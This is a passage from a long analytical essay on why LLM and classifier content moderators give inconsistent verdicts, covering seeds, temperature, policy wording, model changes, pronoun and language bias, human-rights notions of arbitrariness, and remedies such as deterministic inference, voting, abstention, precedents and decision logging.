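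A model's temperature setting strongly affects how consistent it looks. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested models that grade essays and found that the chosen temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated runs, depending on the model. One model became fully deterministic at temperature zero. Each model was also consistently wrong in its own direction, so repeating runs gave a more precise but still wrong result. Essay grading is a different task, but an automated moderator could likewise make the same mistake every time it removed the bus post.

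### The wording of the policy

Every word of a policy can affect the probabilities that an LLM moderator calculates. A platform could write "Remove slurs unless the user is condemning them" or "Users may quote a slur to condemn it. Remove all other slurs." A lawyer would read these as the same rule, but a model might give "remove" a probability of 52% under one version and 48% under the other. At temperature zero, that difference is enough to reverse the decision.

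Real policies leave far more room for such effects. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words in the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and over 26,000 in Meta's. They labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts by hand and gave several models four versions of Bluesky's policy. The shortest version only described each label. The others added the reasons behind the policy, detailed rules and exceptions, or both.

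On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the decision to flag or not to flag stayed the same under all four versions for 95% of posts with Google's Gemma 4 and 96% with Qwen 3.5. Majumdar and colleagues treat this as evidence of stability, and for the typical post it is. But their human labellers found that only 2.7% of the random posts broke the policy. The models changed their verdicts on 4% to 5%, so more posts changed sides than broke the rules. Detailed instructions roughly halved the rate of flagging, mostly by sparing posts that the short version had wrongly caught. Someone whose post is close to the line may therefore depend heavily on how much of the policy the platform puts in the prompt. (Some of the 4% to 5% could also be run-to-run variation, which a temperature of zero doesn't rule out.)

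A model given a longer policy may not use all of it. When Majumdar and colleagues asked the models to quote the rules behind their decisions on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated, Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the policy's 177 rules, and Qwen 3.5 never cited 47.5%. Some rules may not have applied to any of the posts, and a model's citations, like its explanations, may not reflect how it reached its decision. Still, when the two models reached different decisions, they also tended to cite different rules. On posts that one called rude and the other called safe, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 more often cited the exceptions to it.

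*To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of rewording a policy, as opposed to adding detail. The study asked six models to decide when a facilitator should step into an online discussion, which is a less serious decision than removing a post. It used five versions of the same instructions, two of which warned against intervening too often. The judgments stayed broadly consistent across versions, though some models, such as a small Qwen model, seemed more sensitive to the wording than others.

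Instructions that have nothing to do with the rule can also change decisions. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) told four models to adopt one of 16 personality types before labelling hate speech, and the labels changed with the personality. Qwen2.5-7B's labels differed substantially from one type to another. The models the paper names are small and now old, and a platform would have little reason to give its moderation model a personality. But it might well tell the model to act as "an expert content moderator", as Majumdar and colleagues did, and few people would think to test whether that phrase changes any decisions.

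### New models and new policies

Inconsistency is easiest to defend when it comes from a change of policy. If a platform decides in June to allow quoted slurs, it will treat a post from May and an identical post from July differently, and it can explain why. With an LLM moderator, however, editing one rule can also change decisions on posts that the rule doesn't cover, because the edited policy is a new prompt for every post. In the Bluesky test, about 1% of the random posts gained a flag when the researchers added the general reasons behind the policy and lost it again when they added the detailed rules.

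Replacing the model can change decisions even when the published rules stay the same. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked how chatbots handle questions on sensitive topics and found changes that the companies had not documented. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests, and its successor GPT-5 refused 1.2%. Refusing to answer a question is different from removing a post, but a platform that rents a model from such a company faces the same risk of unannounced changes.

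Many sites will soon have to change models because Perspective API, which stopped accepting new users in February 2026, ends service at the end of the year. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how LLMs treat slurs that a community has reclaimed for itself, presents the closure as part of a broader move to LLM-based moderation. It treats it as an open question whether a model given a written policy follows that policy on posts containing these slurs.

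Replacing one moderation system with another can greatly change the score the same text receives. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups to seven systems (Perspective, two dedicated moderation tools and four general LLMs). Each system scored how hateful a sentence was from 0 to 1. For the same set of hateful sentences about "woke people", the average score ranged from 0.417 with OpenAI's moderation tool to 0.943 with Mistral's. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation of the scores across systems was above 0.2.

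The systems' thresholds also differed. OpenAI's tool appeared to flag sentences that scored above about 0.40, and Mistral's flagged those above 0.629. The general LLMs had no fixed threshold. The score at which Claude 3.5 Sonnet started calling a sentence hate speech depended on the group mentioned, and for some slurs it was close to zero.

The most relevant result for the bus post comes from sentences that combine a slur with praise, such as "All [slur] are great people". For slurs against Black people, Claude scored these sentences between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's moderation tool scored them between 0.018 and 0.142. Claude seems to have treated the word itself as the harm, whereas OpenAI's tool gave more weight to the rest of the sentence. A platform that switched from one to the other would in effect change its rule on slurs, even if its written policy stayed the same.

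Fasching and Lelkes gave the LLMs no definition of hate speech because they wanted to see each model's own standard. A platform would supply its policy, and Majumdar and colleagues found that this makes models agree more, with detailed rules helping more than general reasons. With the full policy, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 had an agreement of 0.78, on another scale that corrects for chance, for the posts that Bluesky had already moderated. They agreed more on the other posts. Different labels, such as "sexual" and "porn", count as disagreement in the 0.78 figure, so the two models probably agreed more often on whether to act at all.

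Some of the improvement between the 2025 and 2026 studies probably comes from newer models agreeing more, but the later study also used real posts, a written policy and labels instead of scores, so it is unclear how much is due to the models. Current models also differ in how well they perform with the same instructions. Among the random posts, 55% of those Gemini 3.5 flagged broke the policy according to the human labellers, compared with 31% for GPT-5.6.

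Some of the remaining disagreements may have no right answer. Two of the researchers independently judged which decision was better each time Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 differed, and they agreed only weakly (Cohen's kappa of 0.27). When one model had labelled a post rude and the other safe, the two researchers preferred the same decision in just 40% of cases.

### Small edits near a threshold

A threshold can turn a small difference in score into a different decision. The bus post scored 0.83, just over the platform's limit of 0.80. If the user had written "a man" instead of "a stranger", the score might have been 0.79, and the post would have stayed up with no strike. If the post had scored 0.99, the same edit would not have changed the decision. Posts near the threshold are also the most likely to get a different decision when the seed or model version changes, because a small shift in score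 can move them across it.

Even an LLM moderator with no numerical threshold has a point at which "remove" becomes more probable than "keep". Yue found, for example, that Claude Haiku classified the sentence "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but as harmless when "they" replaced "you".

The error was systematic. Among comments that most human raters had called non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those with no second-person words (such as "you") and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. All seven LLMs in the study had the same tendency, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and five models that anyone can download, so a platform could not have avoided it by switching from one to another.

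People say "you" more often when replying to others than when starting a conversation. In the news comments, 23% of non-toxic opening comments contained a second-person word, compared with 61% of non-toxic comments six or more replies deep. Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the human labels showed a slight fall. When Yue rewrote only the pronouns, two thirds of the false increase disappeared, which is good evidence that the pronouns caused most of it. The false increase among replies grew when Haiku's input also included the comment that each reply answered.

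Most consistency tests would not detect this kind of fault. Haiku gave the same verdict on 97.6% of comments when it labelled them twice, but two people who made the same harmless recommendation could still get different verdicts because one addressed the reader directly. Only a test on altered posts, like the one for the brother's dialect, would reveal the fault.

### The same words in another language

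Translation is a much larger edit, but it also should not change the decision if the meaning stays the same. The largest differences between languages come from chatbots. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot questions about elections in ten languages and measured how often its safeguards blocked an answer. They blocked 93% of answers in English and 23% in Greek for questions about the EU elections, and 96% in English and 20% in German for questions about the US elections. German is a widely used language, so a shortage of training data can't be the whole explanation. The study could not determine whether the cause was technical or a decision by Microsoft.

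Models that judge text also vary by language. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), an LLM's judgments of chatbot answers differed from those of human annotators by more than 5% in six of ten languages. According to the review in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), LLMs across 28 languages had trouble recognising harm that depends on context, particularly subtle forms such as microaggressions. One recent moderation model covers 119 languages and another covers 17, but the data behind such tools relies heavily on machine translations of English examples. A model that learns from English insults translated into Greek may learn little about the insults Greek speakers actually use, or about how they quote an insult to condemn it.

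## When is an inconsistent decision an unjust one?

The random seed used to train a classifier, unlike a change of policy, cannot justify treating two identical posts differently. Gomez and colleagues therefore compare a classifier to a judge who sometimes flips a coin, with each trained copy as a judge and each post as a case. On about a third of the posts, at least two copies disagree purely by chance.

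### The coin-flipping judge

Gomez and colleagues argue that a decision that depends on a random seed does not follow a rule. They consider it partial, because such decisions are more common for posts about some groups than about others, and unaccountable, because detecting the randomness requires training several models and comparing them. They conclude that the procedure is unjust even when the outcome is correct. In their view, the violation is the randomness itself, however often it changes a decision. They would not see a breach of fair procedure or free expression if the models had disagreed just as often for clear and explainable reasons.

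The claim about rules is only partly right. A coin flip would remove half of all insults and half of all birthday greetings, whereas the trained copies agreed on about two thirds of even these hard test posts. Suppose 30 of 35 copies would keep the post about the bus, 5 would remove it, and the platform deployed one of the five. Chance decided the user's case, but only by choosing among classifiers that all respond to what posts contain. This is closer to a court that assigns cases to judges at random, where a defendant may get a strict judge or a lenient one.

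Gomez and colleagues could answer that a strict judge and a lenient one can each defend their reading of the law, whereas nobody can state the different patterns the copies learned as readings of the rule. A researcher might discover that one copy gives the slur more weight than the words around it, which would explain the removal without justifying it. This is a good answer, but it implies that the decision is at fault because it lacks a reason, not because it is random.

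The claim about partiality is weaker. An impartial judge doesn't favour a party, and models may disagree more about posts on one group simply because those posts are harder to judge. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), disagreement among human annotators was also associated with mentions of social groups, as well as with hateful content. Showing discrimination would require evidence that a group loses more lawful posts or gets less protection from abuse, and a rate of disagreement doesn't measure either.

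The point about secrecy holds for the user, who can't know that 30 other copies would have led to a decision in her favor, but less well for the platform, which could train more copies and publish how often their decisions differ.

The last step, that a correct outcome isn't enough, has support from legal philosophy. Afrouzi argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that even an AI that accurately predicted a good judge's rulings would rely on correlations, such as patterns of syntax, rather than the kind of rationale a valid judgment needs. But this objection applies equally to a model that never varies, so if it is right, removing randomness would not solve the problem.

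The coin argument also does not cover the case where all 35 copies wrongly remove the post. Measured arbitrariness for that post is then zero, but the user is no better off. This could easily happen, because models tend to mistake quoted hate for hate, as *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) found on Twitter.

### Human reviewers disagree too

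In the same study, three trained native speakers labelled each of 540,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's own policy. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a chance-corrected measure of agreement among three or more raters) of 0.50 overall, ranging from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish. The annotators saw only the text, and some of the disagreement was probably over whether a tweet was offensive or neutral, which doesn't affect whether it breaks a rule against hate.

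The human figure of 0.50 measures agreement between different people, so it isn't a fair match for the 0.93 that Claude Haiku reached when it labelled the same news comments twice. A fair comparison with Haiku's figure would require asking the same person twice, and *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports no known hate speech study that had done so. The human figure is better compared with agreement between two models. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 reached 0.78 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, which is higher than 0.50, though the posts, labels and policies were different.

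Kappa values also depend heavily on how rare hateful posts are. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives the example of two annotators who label 100 posts, one of which is hateful. If one annotator finds it and the other misses it, they agree on 99 posts but their kappa is zero. Published values for hate speech range from 0.19 to 0.98, so a platform could find a human benchmark that makes almost any model look good by comparison.

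Some models are also much less consistent across runs than Haiku was. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) had language models judge whether claims, including claims in hate speech, were worth fact-checking. In the least consistent result, 70.7% of cases received the same label in all three runs. That task is different from moderation, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model will decide the same case the same way each time.

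Still, these figures give no good reason to think that current LLMs disagree more often than people do. The legal scholar Eric Posner has described an experiment on which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made errors, while AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

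Gomez and colleagues' reply is stronger on the kind of disagreement than on the amount. Human disagreement often has reasons that others can discuss. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) found that annotators from different English-speaking countries agreed less than randomly formed groups did, by 2.62 standard deviations, so their backgrounds explained part of the difference. A platform can discuss whose reading of a slur its rule should follow, but it can't discuss the choice between two random seeds in the same way. The copies of the model also disagreed about some sentences that human annotators had labelled unanimously, so not all of their disagreement reflected human doubt.

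People can also become more consistent. In the 2023 study of low-resource languages, annotators of Burmese posts worked in pairs, and their average agreement rose from 68.75% to 93% by the fourth round. A platform that wants to show its model is as consistent as people are should therefore compare it with a well-trained team.

Even then, a difference between models may not affect the user. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that research on this problem generally hasn't tested whether disagreements between models carry through when a person makes the final decision. In the bus example, no person reviews the score before the removal, so any disagreement carries through in full.

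### Repeatable is not the same as justified

A platform could answer the coin argument by fixing the seed and making its model deterministic. This would be like a judge flipping a coin once and applying the result to every similar case. Everyone would get the same treatment, but the reason for it would still be a coin flip. Repeatability is useful in practice, because an auditor can reproduce the decision and see what changes when one word of the post changes.

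A repeated mistake can do more harm than a random one. In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating someone. Meta had wrongly added the image to a bank of forbidden images, so its software removed the cartoon wherever it appeared. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) records that 98% of the 215 users who appealed won, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board. The software treated identical posts the same way, and the only inconsistency was that users who won their appeals got their posts back.

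Posner raises a related doubt about consistent AI judges. In a war crimes case, sympathy for the defendant slightly influenced human judges, while the models ignored this sympathy and followed the law. Law students also tend to apply rules rigidly, and Posner asked his audience whether they would want students as judges. In a close case, he would rather have a human flip the coin "so we can argue about it".

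### Does an arbitrary decision wrong anyone?

Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that arbitrariness does not in itself wrong the person affected. Of the several meanings of "arbitrary" they consider, they settle on the use of a tool that serves the decision-maker's own goals badly. For example, a lender with a poor test turns away good borrowers and loses money. That is bad for the borrowers, but the lender has no duty to them to pursue its own profit efficiently.

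On one view, the complaint that like cases were decided differently is a complaint about inefficiency. Two people are alike only in relation to some purpose, such as repaying a loan. If a lender's test accepts one good borrower and rejects another, it serves that purpose less well than it could.

Creel and Hellman worry about one system excluding the same person everywhere. They imagine 1,000 job applicants, ten of them well qualified. One model picks nine of the ten and misses Juan, while an equally accurate one misses Alice. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. They recommend choosing at random among the good models for each decision, so that nobody is always left out. This remedy relies on the randomness that Gomez and colleagues condemn. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) lists the arbitrary choice of a model and identical outcomes everywhere as separate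 concerns for individuals.

The argument has some force for moderation, because strikes accumulate. Suppose the user quotes slurs in ten posts, all allowed by the rules, and five strikes close an account. Suppose the same 5 of 35 copies would wrongly remove all ten. If the platform uses one of those five for every post, she loses all ten posts and her account. If it instead draws a copy at random for each post, she loses one or two posts on average, and her chance of losing the account is below 1%.

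But a lottery is easiest to defend when people have equal claims to something they can't all have, such as one kidney for two equally ill patients. An employer has a limited number of jobs, whereas leaving up the post about the bus doesn't stop anyone else from posting. The claims aren't equal either, since the rule allows her post and forbids an insult. Reviewers' time is scarce, though, so a platform could reasonably draw lots to decide which of many equally doubtful posts a person checks.

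Gomez and colleagues can also point out that Creel and Hellman limit their claim to fields that don't set specific criteria for decisions, and accept that arbitrariness matters where other rights are at stake, as in criminal justice. Creel and Hellman add that an employer may wrong applicants by announcing criteria, inviting people to rely on them and then ignoring them. Platforms publish rules, users rely on those rules when they write posts, and free expression is at stake. Creel and Hellman would reply that the wrong is then the broken commitment. This seems right for the bus post. The platform broke its promise to allow quotation, and would have done so whether one copy removed the post or all 35 did.

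### What "arbitrary" means in the Covenant

Lawyers have written little about disagreement between equally good models. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) notes this gap and examines the problem under Canadian anti-discrimination law in employment. The word "arbitrary" has a longer history under the ICCPR, though mostly in other settings, and it does not appear in Article 19, on freedom of expression. The UN Human Rights Committee explains the term most fully in *General comment No. 35* (2014), when discussing detention under Article 9.

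A detention can be lawful and still arbitrary. The Committee's test for arbitrariness includes injustice, inappropriateness, lack of predictability and lack of due process, as well as whether the detention was reasonable, necessary and proportionate. A moderation decision that depends on a random seed is unpredictable, so it fails one part of this test. Whether it fails the others depends on the post and on what the user can do afterwards. Measured arbitrariness is therefore not a substitute for the legal concept. The analogy with detention also needs care, because losing a post is much less serious than losing one's liberty.

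The UN Human Rights Committee also says that a breach of one of Article 14's guarantees for criminal defendants doesn't always make the resulting detention arbitrary. In a Spanish case, a higher court had not reviewed a man's conviction, which violated his right to review but not his right to liberty. By analogy, a flaw in how a platform decides can be a procedural wrong without making every decision arbitrary.

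Strict uniformity can also be arbitrary. A state that detains asylum seekers beyond a brief initial period must consider each case and may not apply a mandatory rule to a broad category. A platform that removed every post containing a slur would be consistent, but it would fail a similar test because it would never consider whether the user was condemning the word.

For expression, the closest requirement comes from the UN Human Rights Committee, which says that a law must guide officials and not leave them unfettered discretion. Nobody exercises discretion in picking a random seed, but disagreement between models can still be evidence of whether a moderation rule is clear enough. If trained people agree on a post but the models disagree, the rule probably gives enough guidance and the models are failing to follow it. If the people disagree too, the rule may be too vague, or the post may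 be ambiguous.

### Four demands called consistency

A user who complains of inconsistency could be asking for any of four things, and a system can meet one while failing another.

One consistency requirement is that a platform gets the same verdict when it reruns the exact same post. The classifier in the example meets this requirement, but an LLM moderator may not. Meeting it doesn't help a user whose post was wrongly removed, because rerunning the post produces the same wrong verdict.

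Like cases should be treated alike, and the purpose of the rule decides which cases are alike. If a woman's post quotes a slur to condemn it, another post that does the same is a like case, but a post that uses the slur as an insult is not, even if most of the words match. The decision to remove her post fails this requirement if changing "a stranger" to "a man" would have saved it. Article 14 of the ICCPR offers little help because its rule on similar cases concerns procedure, not results.

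A platform's enforcement can be far less consistent than any model's decisions. Tonneau and colleagues checked Twitter five months after collecting the tweets and found that only 20.4% of the hateful ones were no longer online, including some that users may have deleted themselves. Someone whose insult Twitter had removed could truthfully say that most hateful tweets stayed up. That is a poor defence unless the platform selected its targets on improper grounds, but it is a much better complaint for someone whose lawful post was removed while those tweets stayed up.

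A post that was acceptable in May should still be acceptable in July unless the platform has announced a change. But when a new model rescans old posts, a user may get a strike for one that the rules allowed when she wrote it. The UN Human Rights Committee treats detention under a retroactive criminal law as arbitrary. A strike is a much smaller penalty, but the user had just as little chance to comply.

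**Equal error rates across groups.** Lawful posts should face the same risk of removal whatever the user's language or dialect. The LLM in the earlier purchasing example did not meet this standard, because speakers of the smaller language lost lawful posts at three times the rate of everyone else. This could happen even if the LLM reached the same decision on each post every time it was rerun. Flipping a coin for every post would give all groups the same error rate, but it would also remove half of everyone's lawful posts.

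### Which differences breach a right

The table treats each decision as if a state had made it. When a company makes the decision, the same rights are standards it should respect under the Guiding Principles.

| What varies | Right most affected | Breach or error? |
|---|---|---|
| A seed or a rerun leads to removal of a post the rule clearly allows | Article 19 | A breach, because the restriction has no basis in the rule; it would be the same breach if every model agreed |
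| A seed or a rerun settles a truly borderline post | Article 19 | Not a breach in itself if the rule is precise and someone can justify the result; otherwise the lack of a reason is the problem |
| Two like posts get different results by chance | Article 26 | Usually an error in one of the two; a lasting difference that nobody can explain is more serious |
| One group loses more lawful posts | Articles 19 and 26 | A likely breach if the gap persists without reasonable and objective grounds |
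| An unannounced update changes what users may post | Article 19 | A breach of legality if users can no longer tell what the rule allows |
| An announced change of policy leads to a different result | None from the change alone | Neither, if the new rule is itself valid and applies only to later posts |

The third row is the least certain. The case about Ireland's special court suggests that an unexplained difference in treatment can breach Article 26, and a user could argue that a seed is not an explanation. But the Irish prosecutor chose deliberately and withheld his reasons, whereas nobody chooses an isolated misclassification.

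Calling a decision an error doesn't end the state's duties. If a lawful post disappears because of a rounding difference, the person who wrote it loses as much as if an official had misread it. A state that left the removal in place after a complaint could breach Article 2(3), whatever caused the mistake.

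## What can a platform do about a model whose answers vary?

Suppose an LLM moderator classifies a post as breaking the rules in 70% of independent runs. If two people publish the same post, there is a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) that the platform removes only the first person's post and a 21% chance that it removes only the second's. The two people therefore get different results 42% of the time. A platform can lower that figure in several ways, though consistent decisions can still be wrong.

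### Making each run repeatable

Deterministic inference, Thinking Machines' fix for variation between runs, makes a model slower. In the company's test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds in normal mode and 55 in deterministic mode, or 42 after engineers improved one routine. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, an open-source program for running LLMs, later cut the average slowdown to about 34%. In one test with 50 trials in each mode, normal mode gave 18 different outputs and deterministic mode gave one. LMSYS still recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

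At a temperature of zero, a model that gives "remove" a probability of 70% always removes the post. At higher temperatures, SGLang lets the operator fix the random draw with a seed for each request. If the platform uses the same seed for every request, identical posts get identical verdicts. If it uses a new seed each time, the verdicts on two identical posts still differ 42% of the time, but an auditor who knows the seed can replay each decision.

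Determinism is therefore most useful for the duty to track harm. It does not remove variation caused by the training seed, the wording of the policy or a small edit to content near a threshold. Thinking Machines notes that a different chip or software version may change the result, so a platform that replaces its servers could alter some verdicts without changing the model.

### Taking a majority vote

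A platform can also run the model several times and follow the majority. With five runs, it removes the 70% post if at least three of them say "remove":

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.837

Two identical posts then get different results with a probability of 2 × 0.837 × 0.163, or about 27%.

| Runs per post | Chance of removal | Chance that two identical posts get different results |
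|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 42% |
| 5 | 84% | 27% |
| 11 | 92% | 14% |
| 21 | 97% | 5% |

Taking the majority vote of five runs costs roughly five times as much as using one run, and it helps least with the closest cases. For a post that the model would remove in 55% of runs, the chance that two reviews give different results falls only from 49.5% to 48%.

Voting also strengthens whatever tendency the model has. If the 70% post is lawful, a five-run vote raises the user's chance of losing it from 70% to 84%. Only about 20% of those removals are unanimous, while 43% are four to one and 37% are three to two. If the platform stores only the majority's verdict, a reviewer can't tell a three-to-two removal from a unanimous one, and the user's case looks more settled than it is. Storing the count as well would take little space and would help reviewers find the posts that most need a second look.

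Voting works better at reducing variation caused by the training seed, at least on the figures from Gomez and colleagues. On a typical contested post in their experiment, two copies of the model disagreed about 24% of the time, but two panels of five copies would disagree only about 4%. The platform would have to train and run five classifiers, which is affordable for small models but not for the largest LLMs.

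### Why more voters may not help

Every run of one model uses the same learned parameters, so if the model tends to mistake quoted slurs for insults, extra runs give a more precise estimate of that tendency but don't correct it. Using different models helps only if they make mistakes on different posts.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for this. Let N voters each be right with probability p, and let ρ be the average correlation between one voter being right and another being right. The variance of the share of voters who are right is:

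p(1 − p) ÷ N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If ρ is zero, the variance approaches zero as voters are added. If ρ is 0.5, the variance with five voters is the same as with about 1.7 independent ones, and even with a thousand it is no lower than with two independent ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that real models share errors, and that the correlation is substantially higher between accurate models and between models with the same developer or base architecture. A platform that picks the most accurate models on the market may therefore get a panel whose models often fail to correct one another's errors.

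In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of multiple-choice legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The 87% figure doesn't carry over to moderation, where a choice between "remove" and "keep" has only one wrong answer. The relevant measure for moderation is how often the models fail on the same posts.

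Choosing more varied models helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared diverse panels of models with equally capable ones on ten benchmarks, and the diverse panels gave fewer wrong answers on all ten. On the general knowledge test MMLU-Pro, wrong answers fell from 9.9 to 9.0 per 100 questions. The largest drop, 4.3 per 100, was on a very hard exam where the diverse panels also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered, so part of the gain came from answering fewer questions.

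Models from different companies share some biases, however. All seven LLMs in Yue's study too often labelled comments containing "you" as toxic. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found that widely used models from five developers were significantly less likely to criticise political regimes that restrict free expression. That evaluation tested what models write, so it doesn't prove that they would moderate criticism of those regimes unfairly. It is still a good reason to test for a shared political bias before relying on a vote among models.

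### Sending contested posts to people

A system can have several models vote and decline to decide when the vote is close. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, trained groups of models that differed only in their random seed. Each group voted, and abstained if a statistical test found that coin flips could plausibly have produced the majority.

At the usual 5% significance level, five models cannot pass this test, because five fair coins all land the same way 6.25% of the time. Ten models need a majority of at least nine to one to pass.

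The experiments used seven datasets on subjects such as credit, medicine and images, but none on moderation. With single models, between 3.7% and 57% of the test cases got contradictory predictions from at least one pair of models. When two groups of ten models both gave an answer, they never contradicted each other. Groups of ten abstained on 2.6% to 5.9% of cases in six datasets and on 29% in the seventh, a small credit dataset. Groups of twenty abstained less often. Ordinary voting also reduced contradictions but didn't eliminate them.

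A platform could apply the same test to ten runs of one LLM. For the 70% post, the system would remove it about 15% of the time, almost never clear it, and send it to a person about 85% of the time. If two users posted identical copies, the system would hardly ever remove one and clear the other. But about 25% of the time, it would send one user's copy to a human reviewer and remove the other's automatically. The users would then face unequal procedures instead of unequal verdicts, which is a real improvement only if the second user can easily reach a person too.

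Abstention also can't catch mistakes that the model makes consistently. If the model wrongly removes the bus post in 99% of runs, ten runs will all agree about 90% of the time. Gomez and colleagues suggest that the subject of a post or the kind of harmful speech should sometimes trigger more human review. For example, a platform could send every post that appears to quote a slur to a human reviewer, even when all the runs agree.

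Running a model ten times on every post takes a lot of computing, so researchers have looked for signs of uncertainty that take less. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) had an LLM answer "yes", "no", "not enough evidence" or "the policy doesn't settle this". A second, much simpler model then used the probabilities behind the answer and the LLM's stated confidence to estimate how likely the answer was to be right. If that estimate fell below a threshold, the case went to a person.

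The method worked well on English texts. With GPT-4o-mini, it sent 148 of about 900 cases to people, while the best simple measure of uncertainty sent 331. It also separated right answers from wrong ones better, giving the right answer the higher score in 93% of randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer, up from 84%. Results on videos in 12 languages were mixed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the method cut the number of cases sent to people from 90 to 20, but it separated right from wrong answers less well than the simple measure did. These are older models, but a platform using newer ones can also report fewer referrals to people without having become better at choosing which cases to refer.

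Bachar and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Zefr, estimated the cost of a mistake from the business a company would lose when customers left. Under the Guiding Principles, a platform would start from the harm to people instead. The method's separate answer for gaps in the policy is still valuable. If many posts quoting slurs received that answer, staff would know to rewrite the rule, which reviewing individual posts would not fix.

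*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) audited a moderation model on 142,658 comments and found that human disagreement was nearly unrelated to the risk of a bad decision. The spread in the model's answers was the better guide to which comments people disagreed about, but the model's confidence was more useful for limiting the consequences of mistakes. A platform may therefore need one signal to find unclear rules and another to prevent wrongful removals.

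*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) proposes another signal, the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers. This signal also needs testing on real posts, because the study used artificial ones. In tests by Bachar and colleagues, asking models to reason step by step made them more confident but did not make their confidence more accurate.

### Using earlier decisions as precedents

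Once a person has ruled on a contested post, the platform can reuse the decision. It stores the post, the decision and the reason. When a similar post arrives, software finds the closest stored cases and adds them to the LLM's prompt. For the bus post, a useful precedent would be a decision to allow a user to repeat a slur in order to condemn it.

Precedents can make similar posts more likely to get similar results, and they carry over when the platform changes its model. Platforms could publish them with names removed, which would help users foresee how a vague rule applies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that more reliable answers must come from better models or from grounding (basing answers on supplied sources), because consensus doesn't make answers more reliable.

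The search may retrieve the wrong precedent, though. A post that uses the same slur as an insult could share more words with the bus post than another condemnation does, and the LLM might then follow the wrong example. Each new precedent also changes the prompt for later posts, so the collection becomes a source of variation. A wrong precedent can cause the same mistake thousands of times, as the cartoon in Meta's image bank did. Someone has to remove precedents when an appeal overturns them or the rule changes.

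### Testing before an update

An update can change decisions without anyone intending it. To prevent this, a platform can freeze the model version, prompt and policy text together, and change any of them only after testing the change on a fixed set of cases with agreed answers.

When a platform tests a model update, it should count changed decisions as well as measure average accuracy, since new mistakes and corrections can cancel out in the average. It also needs to know how often the old version gives different verdicts on the same content. At the 2.4% rate that Yue measured for Claude Haiku, about 240 of 10,000 verdicts would change on a rerun without any update.

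A platform should also break down results by topic. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, GPT-5 refused few requests overall but did so most often on topics related to abortion, while OpenAI's separate moderation tool most often flagged responses on topics that are sensitive in China.

The set should include altered copies of posts, for example with a changed pronoun or dialect, and staff should try several wordings of the prompt. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, tested 11 prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of scores across prompts was about 0.073 for a small Qwen model and 0.032 for a larger one. A larger model may therefore be less sensitive to wording.

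Freezing a model also has drawbacks, since it won't learn new slang and its supplier may retire it. The fixed cases become less informative if engineers keep adjusting the system to pass them. A platform can keep some cases secret from the engineers and add new ones regularly, while retaining enough old ones to compare versions. For very large platforms in the EU, such a test could be part of the risk assessment that the DSA requires before certain launches.

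### Keeping a record of each decision

To reconstruct a decision months later, the platform needs to have recorded what went into it. A useful log would contain:

- the post and any surrounding conversation the model received;
- the model version, full prompt, policy text and retrieved precedents;
- the temperature, random seed, threshold, and software and hardware versions;
- the verdict, its probability or vote count, and anything a person later changed.

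If inference is deterministic, staff can use this record to repeat the decision exactly. Otherwise, they can run the same version many times to estimate whether the user lost a close case or a one-sided one. The record also helps the platform provide a remedy. If the prompt used between 3 and 9 May omitted the exception for quotation, the platform can find every post it removed under that prompt, including posts by users who never appealed.

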